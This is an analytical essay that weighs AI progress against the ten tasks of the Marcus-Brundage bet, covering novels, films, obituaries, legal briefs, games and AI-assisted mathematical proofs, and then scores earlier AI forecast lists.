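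The case closest to task 7 is *C'était ça ou mourir* (It Was That or Die), a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien about a man who flees gang violence in Haiti. It was a bestseller and had won several awards, according to Digital Trends' *France's top literary prize drops a bestselling novel*. It was also among more than a dozen titles on the first longlist for the Prix Goncourt, France's top literary prize. On 25 September 2026 the Goncourt Academy removed it, saying it was "in all likelihood, very largely the product of artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *French literary prize removes novel from longlist after AI claims*. Orélien denies using AI to write the book and says he used it only for research. He has admitted to plagiarism in earlier work. His Canadian publisher has since cut ties with him.

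If Orélien is telling the truth, the affair shows only how unreliable such accusations are. If the Academy is right, AI wrote most of a novel that the Academy's own members had placed among the year's best, and AI can write much better prose at novel length than the published research suggests. Even then, the judges of the bet couldn't credit AI with the book, because nobody knows how much a person planned, selected and rewrote.

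A new French award for fiction written with AI, the Prix Pascal de Littérature IA, may provide better records because entrants must submit their prompts and describe their process. None of the cases above involves a screenplay.

### Taste or social recognition

When the Goncourt Academy dropped Orélien's novel, it described its role as honouring "literature written by women and men". The Indian Express' *When AI vies for literary glory* similarly argues that literature is more than an end product, because its meaning also comes from a person's effort to express experience. The MFA writers learned from Chakrabarty and Dhillon that they had preferred AI excerpts. In later interviews with 21 of them, many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some moved toward a similar view, that the point of writing is process and intention instead of aesthetic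 quality.

This makes a bad test of AI, though it may be a good account of why people value literature. If a book counts as great partly because a person wrote it, no AI system could pass task 7, however good its sentences, and we would learn nothing about its abilities from its failure. Critics of the task can also cite the label experiment, in which readers judged the same passage more favorably when they thought a human had written it. On this view, tasks 7 and 8 measure literary institutions' acceptance of AI more than they measure what AI can do.

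But the word "calibre" lets the judges avoid this problem by assessing only the text, preferably without knowing who or what wrote it. Judged this way, the tasks test abilities that formal benchmarks mostly miss. A novelist has to find a subject, keep a purpose in mind over 100,000 words, and notice when an error-free chapter is lifeless.

Recognizing a great novel may turn out to be harder for an AI system than, writing one. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the cost of generating 100,000 words with a prompted model at about $3, so the bet's suggested limit of $1 million would pay for more than 300,000 rough novels. By Marcus's "at least occasionally" standard, one great novel among them might be enough, but the system would have to find it with little or no human involvement. *Fabula* cites research from late 2023 in which models couldn't judge creative writing by tests that experts had designed.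 Newer models are probably better critics, but they would have to be very good to pick a Pulitzer-calibre book out of 300,000 manuscripts.

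## How far have AI systems got with the other seven tasks?

Marcus forecast that AI would solve at most four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, and added that he wouldn't be shocked if it had reliably solved none by then. *2025 in AI predictions* graded the forecast correct, although it said AI could perhaps pass the reading task. On 2 September 2026, Marcus wrote that the number solved "still looks to be approximately zero", but he didn't go through the tasks one by one.

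In the same collection, Brundage expected "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027. A system like that would presumably win him the bet. Both men could still be right, because Marcus was describing September 2026, almost 16 months before Brundage's date.

At one point, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Metaculus users also gave a 96% chance that AI would do at least three of his five 2022 tasks before 2030. They gave 99% for the novel task and 90% for the proof task. The 2022 list's later deadline explains some of the gap, and that list contains no prize-calibre work.

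How many tasks AI has done also depends on how strictly one reads them. A strict reading requires that AI meet every word of a task and that someone other than the developer has checked the result, while a lenient reading accepts a convincing demonstration of something very similar. The bettors asked the judges to decide what is technically feasible, which leans towards the lenient reading, but they also wrote words like "reliably" and "almost any" into the tasks, which lean towards the strict one.

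### New novels and films

To test task 2, judges need novels that the system hasn't already read about. NoCha, a benchmark that Marzena Karpinska and colleagues published in 2024, uses recently published fiction for this reason. People who had read the 67 books in the benchmark wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about them. One claim in each pair is true, and the other is nearly identical but false. The model receives the whole book and judges each claim separately. It scores a point only if it gets both claims in a pair right, so answering "true" every time would score zero.

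Random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o did best of the models tested, with 55.8%, while human readers found the task easy. If a model's two answers in each pair were independent, a score of 55.8% would mean it judged about three-quarters of individual claims correctly. Models did worse on claims that depended on the whole book than on claims that a single sentence could settle. This matters for the bet because task 2 asks for answers that go "beyond the literal text".

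GPT-4o is more than two years old, so its score is weak evidence of what AI can do now. More recently, the automatic judge of AI-written stories was wrong about four of the eight contradictions it flagged. Eight is a tiny sample, but a system that reports contradictions that aren't there is unlikely to answer questions about a whole novel reliably.

The judges could settle the matter fairly cheaply by buying ten novels in the week of publication, writing 20 questions about each, and giving the questions to both the AI and a few people who had just finished the books. With 200 questions, a score of 95% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. The human scores would matter as much as the AI's, since ordinary readers forget minor characters and miss hints.

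Films are harder to test. A two-hour film at 24 frames a second has 172,800 frames. A system that samples one frame per second processes 7,200 of them and will miss about half of all glances that last half a second. But it can get most of the plot from the dialogue alone, so the judges would need some questions that can be answered only from the pictures.

In 2025 Emmanouil Zaranis and colleagues applied the paired-claim design to more than 50 full-length films, in a benchmark called MF². The claims cover characters' motives and emotions, causes, and the order of events, which is close to the wording of task 1. The best models did much worse than people. The films were open-licensed, and the models may have seen descriptions of their plots in training, so their scores could overstate their ability. But these results too come from an earlier generation of systems.

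Neither benchmark covers the requirement to know when to laugh. The judges could record where a cinema audience laughs and ask the system to mark the same moments. They would also need to give some individual viewers the same task for comparison, because people working alone would disagree with the audience too.

The novel task is probably done on the lenient reading, but the film task is doubtful because the published evidence is older and less favourable. Neither counts as done on the strict reading until somebody tests a current system on new works alongside people.

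### Biographies and obituaries

Language models write fluently at the length of an obituary, so the main risk is that they make up facts. Sewon Min and colleagues measured this in 2023 with FActScore, which breaks a biography into single factual statements and checks each against a reliable source, in this case Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported only 58% of the statements in ChatGPT's biographies.

Newer models did not always hallucinate less. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it reported that the model hallucinated on 33% of questions in PersonQA, an internal test about public figures, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1.

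These results measure what a model can recall without looking anything up. The bet allows a system to read about its subject first and requires it to use reliable sources, so a fair test would give it a search engine and a newspaper archive. Its error rate should then be far lower, but an obituary contains many facts. If an obituary has 80 checkable statements and mistakes are independent, a system that gets 99% of statements right would produce an error-free obituary only 45% of the time. At 99.9%, that would rise to 92%.

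People also make mistakes in biographies and obituaries. In 2009 the New York Times corrected seven errors in one appraisal of the newsreader Walter Cronkite, whose life was well documented. The bet excludes only "obvious" inventions, and a judge who held AI to the newspaper's usual standard would forgive an occasional wrong date but not an invented quotation or marriage.

The amendment that set the New York Times standard made the task harder in a way that error rates don't measure. Obituary writers often phone relatives and former colleagues, and some of the best details come from those calls. A system that works only from published material can write a good obituary of a film star but a bad one of a household object's inventor who had never been interviewed, and the judges could choose either kind of subject.

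A current system with search would probably pass the obituary task if the judge were lenient, especially for famous people. A stricter test would require perhaps 20 obituaries of people who had just died, a fact-checker for each, and an editor to compare them with the newspaper's own without knowing which was which.

### Legal briefs

Lawyers and people representing themselves keep submitting court documents that cite cases AI has made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a database of court decisions that deal with these inventions, which held more than 500 decisions by November 2025. The database shows that many people file AI text without checking it, but not how often AI invents cases, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI and contained no inventions. The people who get caught are also those who took the least care, often with a general chatbot, whereas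 the bet concerns the best system available.

In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested specialised legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which look up real documents before they answer. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. The researchers counted as a hallucination any false statement, and any citation of a real case that didn't support the claim attached to it. Task 5 forbids only invented cases, so the comparable rate would be lower.

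A year later Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which law students did realistic legal work with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview or with Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources. Both tools improved the quality of the work on most tasks. The students' work contained more hallucinations with o1-preview than without AI, but about the same number with Vincent AI. The trial tested students working with AI, so it doesn't show that a system could write the whole brief by itself.

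Avoiding invented cases should now be the easier of the two requirements in task 5. A system can look up every citation in a database of judgments, delete any that don't exist and try again, with no lawyer involved. It can do much the same for quotations, but it can't use a database to check whether an argument is persuasive. To test that, the people judging the task could take some recent disputes, give the system the same papers the lawyers had, and ask retired judges to compare its briefs with the ones the lawyers filed.

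A system with access to case law probably meets the lenient reading, especially since task 5 doesn't include the word "reliably". The strict reading requires the blind comparison.

### New video games

AI has made obvious progress in games. In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 became the first Claude model to finish Pokémon Red, taking about 112,000 steps over several months (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). In June, the newer Claude model Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. Planned Obsolescence estimates that this isn't far from what a typical ten-year-old would need.

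In January, the writer forecast with 80% confidence that by the end of the year AI would match a ten-year-old at a game like Pokémon, without special training and with no more help than an existing public harness gave. The writer now considers this done, and argues that AI may learn the game more efficiently than a child. On the writer's rough estimates, a child's brain does about 10^15 operations a second, and a leading model does about 4 × 10^11 for each token. Over 50 hours, the child would use as much computation as a model that processed 450 million tokens. The comparison leaves out both the computation used to train the model and the child's first ten years.

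Pokémon Red isn't a new game, though. It dates from the 1990s, and the web is full of guides to it, many of which must have been in the models' training data. The time taken is less of a problem than it looks, because task 4 requires a player to master only the basics within hours, and finishing the game goes well beyond that.

Slay the Spire 2 is a better test because it is recent. In this card game, players build a deck as they climb a tower, and they can raise the difficulty through "Ascension" levels. Planned Obsolescence reports that agents won six of ten runs at the standard difficulty, which is the lowest, and none of 21 at Ascension 2, so their true success rate at Ascension 2 was probably below about 13%. The agents' harness was built for this game and did some of the work that a human player would do alone. Still, a beginner who won more than half of their games at the standard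 difficulty would have mastered the basics.

ARC-AGI-3 tests the other half of task 4, solving original puzzles in the game's world, since a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September, or 99% with a special harness.

The 99% is the relevant score for the bet if the harness that produced it also works for games outside the benchmark. The bet is only about whether a system exists that can do the task, and it allows some tailoring, so the harness counts as part of the system. A harness that works only for ARC-AGI-3 would deserve less credit, like the Slay the Spire harness. The 63% is the better score for comparing models, because every model gets the same ordinary harness.

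A lenient judge could say that AI systems pass task 4 today, but a strict judge would not, because the task covers "almost any new video game". ARC-AGI-3's puzzles are visually much simpler than a commercial game, and they don't require fast reactions or a sense of three-dimensional space. A strict test would use a dozen games of different kinds in the week they came out and compare AI systems with people who had never played them.

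### Scientific discoveries

Most of the evidence on task 9 comes from mathematics, where AI systems progressed very quickly in the second half of 2026. In July, several got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By mid-August, Planned Obsolescence had counted proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, all verified by proof-checking programs.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem is whether an idealised three-dimensional, incompressible fluid that starts out moving smoothly will always stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. They can keep track of the fluid's total energy, but this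 isn't enough to rule out ever smaller and faster whirls, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains.

OpenAI's agents constructed a blowup in a fluid that starts at rest and is then pushed by an outside force. Clay's official statement allows such a force in two of the four routes to the prize, but many mathematicians care more about a fluid with no outside force. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) describes the use of a force as a controversial loophole.

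Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model and directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, produced the proof in about 88 hours. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

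#### Is the proof right?

Mathematicians believe OpenAI's solution is correct, and its verification in Lean is strong evidence for that. But in October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). If so, Lean has verified only the proof in the code, and the written proof still needs checking.

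Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its own review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a solution to have been published for at least two years and to be generally accepted, so Clay cannot rule on this proof before the bet's deadline. The judges will have to decide for themselves, with help from specialists.

#### How much did people contribute?

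Task 9 allows "little or no human involvement". OpenAI's mathematicians didn't write the proof, but the agents built on substantial earlier work by people. TechCentral.ie's *Stokes, spoilers and the rise of ‘vibe mathing’* (2026) reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the underlying strategy, and that Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's statement of the problem, has called them the heroes of the story.

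Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had also spent about a year on the problem with AI help. OpenAI started its own attempt after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. It took the same broad approach, which Buckmaster said "almost nobody" else was pursuing (Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*). Buckmaster had kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and asked whether these had influenced the model. OpenAI first said it couldn't rule this out. Two days after the announcement, it said an internal investigation had ruled it out.

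The agents may also have had more direct help. OhmyNews' *인공지능이 '나비에-스토크스 방정식'을 풀었다는 거짓말*, a Korean opinion piece hostile to AI companies, claims that OpenAI's researchers picked out useful intermediate results and passed them to other groups of agents as hints. If true, this matters because it would take an expert to recognise which results were useful. The judges would need OpenAI's logs to check the claim.

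Estimates of the cost vary widely. TechCentral.ie cites one of about $1 million, which equals the bet's suggested limit for computing, and Understanding AI puts it in the millions. OhmyNews mentions an outside estimate of $22.5 million, at customer prices, for all the problems that OpenAI attempted. In that estimate, Navier–Stokes used some 130 billion of about 300 billion output tokens, so its share would be nearly $10 million. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, and the same work will probably be cheaper by the end of 2027.

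#### The results since September

On 6 October OpenAI released another 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, objected that the company had disclosed almost nothing about its method. OpenAI hadn't said how often the system failed, or whether the system wrote each proof in one go or went back and forth with Lean. He concluded that the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that wouldn't work outside mathematics. The complaint is fair, because 722 successes in 1,000 attempts would show a far more reliable system than 722 in 100,000.

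Three more claims followed on 26 October. One was a proof, in any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space a needle can sweep out as it turns. Mathematicians had previously proved it only in up to three dimensions. Another claim was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. OpenAI released the AI's output for both so that experts could study it.

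The last concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI claimed to have solved only one of the Millennium problem's two parts, which asks whether the theory is mathematically sound. OpenAI convened a committee of five physicists, which said on 10 November that it was satisfied. Its members had checked that about a million lines of Lean code stated the right problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released.

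Then, on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and the prime number theorem, proved in 1896, gives an estimate of how many there are below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the true count differs from this estimate as little as possible. Computers had confirmed the hypothesis in trillions of cases, but this couldn't prove it because there are infinitely many cases.

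Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps and, he wrote, "far outpaced me". He admitted that his summary of those steps "might make zero sense". James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was 98 or 99% sure the proof was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026).

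That article adds that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the Lean code states the real hypothesis. But Hindustan Times elsewhere quotes a joint statement of 21 November in which the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its mathematical library certify both the Lean version of the hypothesis and the proof. The quotation is specific and dated, so the first article was probably out of date.

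On the same day as the Riemann announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper that claims a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force. This would answer the objection to OpenAI's result. One step depends on a file of numerical data that they haven't released, so outsiders can't fully check it yet.

#### Are these Nobel-calibre discoveries?

Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but a Millennium Prize is at least as hard to win. Until this year, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years. If "Nobel-calibre" means important and difficult, AI has met the standard.

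It is harder to show that these results are "paradigm-shifting". Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, and many published results assume it. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, called OpenAI's proof a "very important milestone" but doubted that it would change how physicists work. He added that the techniques went back to Tadeusz Balaban's work in the 1980s, and that ten people like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis fits the description better because it overturns something that experts had assumed to be true.

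A result can't change how a field thinks until people in the field understand it. The Brown University mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano said of OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much" (NPR, *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). He thought that it could help the field after serious rewriting. The mathematician Terence Tao compared using AI to solve large numbers of open problems to digging up an archaeological site with an excavator, which may recover the treasure but destroys the context that gave it meaning.

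Marcus can also argue that task 9 wasn't meant to cover mathematics, since it requires scientific discoveries and the bet has a separate task for proofs. In mathematics a program can reject every wrong answer within seconds, so a system can try thousands of bad ideas. In biology or physics it would have to wait for an experiment. Success in mathematics is therefore limited evidence about the rest of science.

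A lenient judge should still pass task 9, since it would be strange to say that proving the Riemann hypothesis falls short of the standard of a Nobel Prize. A strict judge could reasonably refuse, and the best reason is that humans were involved. Alpöge, an accomplished mathematician, picked the route, and several others directed OpenAI's agents.

### Converting proofs from the literature

The same projects are the best evidence on task 10. GPT-6 Astra formalised a 166-page proof in 17 hours. At that speed, formalising 20 papers of that length one after another would take about two weeks. The Yang–Mills and Riemann proofs show that AI can also keep a formal proof consistent over a million lines or more, far more than an ordinary paper would need.

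But the systems were formalising proofs that AI had found, so they could change an argument that was hard to express in Lean, or write the Lean version first. In Task 10, the system has to translate the proof in a human-written paper into symbolic form, and such papers often have gaps that the author expected other specialists to fill.

Hansen's finding shows why the difference matters. If the Navier–Stokes paper had been one of the 20, the system would have produced a correct proof of the theorem by a different method from the paper's. Some judges would accept it because it establishes the theorem. But it would not show whether the published argument contains a mistake, and finding such mistakes is one of the main reasons to formalise the literature. Hindustan Times reported that Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, complained in October that the AI companies were doing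 only one part of the job.

There is some evidence on human proofs too. In September 2025 the start-up Math Inc. announced that its agent Gauss had formalised the strong prime number theorem in three weeks. Tao and Alex Kontorovich, a Rutgers mathematician, had set this as a challenge in January 2024, and a group of volunteers had been working towards it. People gave Gauss detailed outlines to follow, which ordinary papers don't include.

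Task 10 looks like the one AI is closest to passing in full, especially since the bettors limited it to papers whose background is already in formal libraries or close to it. A system that can formalise a Millennium problem should manage most such papers. Getting 20 out of 20 is still demanding, though, and none of these projects tested a system on 20 papers that someone else had chosen from different areas of mathematics. Such a test would cost little compared with what OpenAI has already spent, so the judges could have an answer well before the deadline.

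### The seven verdicts

Marcus's "approximately zero" is defensible on the strict reading, though it was more defensible in September than in late November. On the lenient reading, AI has probably done six of the seven tasks, with the film in doubt. Even if the judges agreed, this would not settle the bet, because Brundage needs more or less the same system to do eight of the ten tasks. Claude models finished the Pokémon games and helped with the Riemann hypothesis, the ARC-AGI-3 score is GPT-6 Astra's, and an unreleased OpenAI model solved Navier–Stokes. One of these models could perhaps do all of this, but nobody has shown that.

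| Task | Strict reading | Lenient reading | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Film | Not shown | Doubtful | A current system's answers on new films, next to viewers' answers |
| 2. Novel | Not shown | Probably done | The same for new novels |
| 3. Biographies and obituaries | Not shown | Probably done | Fact-checked obituaries of the newly dead, including obscure people |
| 4. Video game | Not shown | Done | A dozen new games of different kinds, with one harness |
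| 5. Legal briefs | Not shown | Probably done | A blind comparison with briefs that lawyers filed |
| 9. Discoveries | No, because experts chose the approach | Done, in mathematics | A major result with almost no human direction, or one outside mathematics |
| 10. Proofs | Not shown | Probably done | A run on 20 papers that somebody else has chosen |

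## How did earlier lists turn out?

The Marcus-Brundage bet has more than a year to run, but several older lists have reached their deadlines, and the people who made some others have scored them early. Herbert Simon's four predictions fell due in November 1967, and none had come true by then. Chess programs were only starting to enter amateur tournaments, and no computer beat the world champion until 1997. His other predictions are harder to date:

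- **Theorem.** In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, which had defeated algebraists for about 60 years. But Simon wanted the computer to discover an important theorem as well as prove it, and people had posed this one.
- **Music.** David Cope's composing program imitated Bach well enough that an audience in Oregon took one of its pieces for the real thing in 1997. The audience weren't critics, though.
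- **Psychology.** Most theories in psychology still don't take the form of computer programs.

On a generous reading, three of the four came true about 30 years late.

### Seven milestones by 2026

More recent pessimists have made the opposite mistake. In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance above 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. In response, Matthew Barnett, who forecasts AI progress, and Tamay Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They offered to bet up to $1,000 that at most one of seven milestones would occur by 1 January 2026.

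Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against Barnett and Besiroglu's $500. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500 on a version that runs to 1 January 2030. Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning that version to break even, and Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose it.

Some readers thought this bet was a strange answer to the post. A person who puts the chance of dangerous AI at 30% has no obvious reason to accept a bet that breaks even at 75%. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should consider the milestones much more likely.

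The threshold was also harsher on the two pessimists, Barnett and Besiroglu, than it looks. They had to be right about nearly every item, because if each milestone had an independent 23% chance of happening by 2026, the chance of at least two happening would be 50%. Brundage, by contrast, needs eight tasks out of ten. If the tasks were independent and equally likely, each would need a 74% chance to give him an even chance of winning, and about 89% for him to break even at the odds he accepted.

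#### What Barnett had missed

Barnett's confidence lasted less than three months. At the end of June 2022, Google's Minerva model solved just over half the problems in MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics on which the previous record was 6.9%. Barnett had relied on other people, including the dataset's creators, who said it was hard. After Minerva's result, he downloaded it and read the problems himself.

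Many of the dataset's problems needed only a standard method and some arithmetic, and Wolfram Alpha, a calculator website, could solve a few of them. Barnett later estimated that about 80% were routine. The 6.9% record was misleading too, because it came from a version of GPT-2, a small model even then, and nobody had fine-tuned a larger one on the problems. Barnett lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. But he moved his median date for AGI by only a few years, since he had mostly learned that the dataset was easy.

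One reader thought Barnett should have moved it further. The reader argued that if existing models could already do much of MATH, they had been more capable in April than Barnett realised, which was also a reason to expect AGI sooner. The reader offered a second bet with a harder item in place of MATH. Barnett declined because he knew of no good replacement and didn't want to be careless again.

His retrospective found something wrong with almost every milestone:

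| Milestone | Barnett's later view | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing gets 25%, and scores were rising fast | Unclear, because some questions are faulty |
| A training run of over 10^30 operations, or one using $1 billion of computing at cloud prices | Easily met if the trend continued | Probably, by cost |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | Mostly routine problems | Yes, in 2024 |
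| Over 80% on the competition problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, at the first attempt | Wrong programs could pass its tests | Unclear, because developers moved to other benchmarks |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Perhaps easier than he had heard | Yes, in 2025 |
| A robot that reliably does the dishes at close to human speed | Still thought he was right | Doubtful |
| Tesla's self-driving makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not very far, since most people drive more in a lifetime | Doubtful |

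Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, although he didn't think he had lost yet. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required more than 80% in each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Besiroglu didn't concede until 23 December. Traders on Manifold also expected them to lose, giving them a 9% chance on the 2026 version in September 2024 (*Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*) and a 2% chance on the 2030 version by February 2025.

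They would probably have lost on the original terms too. OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% on MATH in 2024. DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad that summer, and AI systems reached gold a year later, so two milestones were met before the deadline. Someone could still challenge the MATH score, because the terms exclude any system that had seen test problems in training, and some of the MATH problems have probably leaked.

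People might still disagree about whether a system has met the MMLU milestone, which looked like one of the easiest. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) reports errors in 57% of the virology questions checked. A system that knew virology perfectly could score below 80% in that subject, because it would lose marks wherever the answer key is wrong.

#### The robot and the Tesla

The two physical milestones have much stricter pass criteria than their short descriptions suggest. The robot must load and unload a dishwasher with an error rate below 1%, starting from natural arrangements of dishes, and take less than 120% of the average human time. A video counts only if it comes with failure rates and enough information to time at least ten dishes. Boston Dynamics showed a robot putting a glass into a dishwasher in 2016, and other companies have since released more impressive footage,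 but an edited video is weak evidence that a robot can do the task reliably.

The Tesla milestone requires the company itself to publish an error rate that covers all the roads and weather drivers normally encounter and includes mistakes that a human driver corrected. Tesla has published crash rates for supervised driving, but these leave out mistakes that the driver corrected in time to prevent a crash. The published figures therefore don't show how close the cars are to meeting the standard.

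Barnett thought these items belonged on a list about AGI. He said he would be "genuinely baffled" if AGI were imminent while AI still couldn't drive, wash dishes or solve mathematical word problems. The original poster disagreed. He argued that driving and handling objects require an excellent model of the visual world, and that a system could become dangerous through software engineering without one. Of the seven milestones, he considered only MMLU and APPS likely in the future he envisioned, though he knew less about the two mathematical ones. So far his view has held up better than Barnett's, because AI systems now solve famous open problems in mathematics, while it is still unclear whether they can wash dishes.

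### Ten forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher behind Planned Obsolescence, attached probabilities to her list. In January 2026 she chose an easier and a harder task in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. In August she scored all ten with a lot of help from the AI models Fable and Sol. Her post uses "falsified" where an AI has done the task, even for tasks she had expected it to do. In plainer terms, these were her verdicts as of 13 August:

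| Field | Easier task (80%) | Verdict | Harder task (20%) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play a game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player's win rate at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video with at least two characters | Not yet, but on track | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet, but possible this year |
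| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that sell on Steam | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous, but "beaten in spirit" |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, games were a bit ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on schedule. Her conclusion fairly summarizes her verdicts, but ten items are too few to show much about whether her probabilities were right. If each of the five easier tasks had the 80% chance she gave it, independently of the others, AI would do all five 33% of the time and exactly four 41% of the time. Only two or fewer successes, which would happen about 6% of the time, would suggest that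 she had been far too optimistic.

Several verdicts also depended on what she meant in January. On mathematics, she had been thinking mainly about whether AI could prove a publishable result. By August, AI had proved more than a dozen, but people told her that AI agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper alone. A month later, mathematicians made a similar complaint about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper.

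The Slay the Spire task changed slightly between her two posts. In January, the AI had to match "a top player" after "some time to learn the game". The August version specifies a top player with 50 hours of practice and gives the AI a comparable amount of time. Agents were losing so often that the verdict would be the same under both versions, but the change could have affected a closer result.

Cotra hadn't set exact budgets, because she thought AI usually either can't do a task at any realistic price or can do it very cheaply. The birthday party was a possible exception. In August she thought AI might be able to organise one only with more preparation and computing than anyone would want to pay for. Fable guessed that somebody had probably already done it without publishing the result. Sol didn't think so, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view. Fable had also overestimated AI's ability to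 make the four-minute video at first. When Cotra asked both models for specific examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

She was much surer about the wedding. Plenty of people would pay for an AI wedding planner, and she thought she would have heard about the first wedding that AI planned from start to finish. She expected agents' lapses in reliability and judgement to cause serious trouble in a project of that size.

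#### The olympiad scores

The verdict on the hardest olympiad problem is based on Cotra's report that several AI systems scored a perfect 42 at the July 2026 contest in Shanghai, which had six problems worth seven points each. The year before, AI systems had won gold without solving the sixth problem.

She doesn't say who marked the answers. In 2025, the olympiad's own coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI recruited former medallists to grade its model's. If companies marked their own systems' answers again in 2026, the perfect scores aren't official until the organisers confirm them.

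Even so, her verdict is probably right. It holds if just one system solved one problem, so an overgenerous mark elsewhere wouldn't change it. AI systems were also producing machine-checked proofs of open research questions that same summer, so it would be surprising if none of them could solve a problem written for teenagers.

### Marcus's prediction for 2025

The day after announcing his bet with Brundage, Marcus predicted with high confidence in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that AI would solve at most four of the tasks. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he judged that forecast correct and added that AI had perhaps not solved any. Jessica Taylor, who compiled *2025 in AI predictions*, independently reached the same verdict.

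Neither of them tested a system on the tasks, and the judges of the bet were not involved. That matters less than it would if the result were close, because an AI system would have needed to do five tasks to prove Marcus wrong, and Taylor could find only one plausible candidate. But with about four months of the year left, traders in a market listed on Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* put the chance of AI doing more than four at 28%. Some of them presumably read the tasks much more leniently than Marcus does.

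By his own count, Marcus got 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 right, but many of them were safe. He predicted, for example, that copyright lawsuits would continue and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* gave a similar workforce prediction a 99.9% chance in November 2025. Marcus's prediction about the ten tasks was riskier, so it deserves more credit.

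Taylor's collection also includes Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Taylor marked it false. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, from a different model, only about eight months after the deadline.

Scorers can disagree even about tasks that sound easy to judge. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* concluded that AI had not yet written a high-school essay that would get high marks. A reader was surprised, since writing such essays seemed to be one of the main uses of ChatGPT.

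### What forecasters expected

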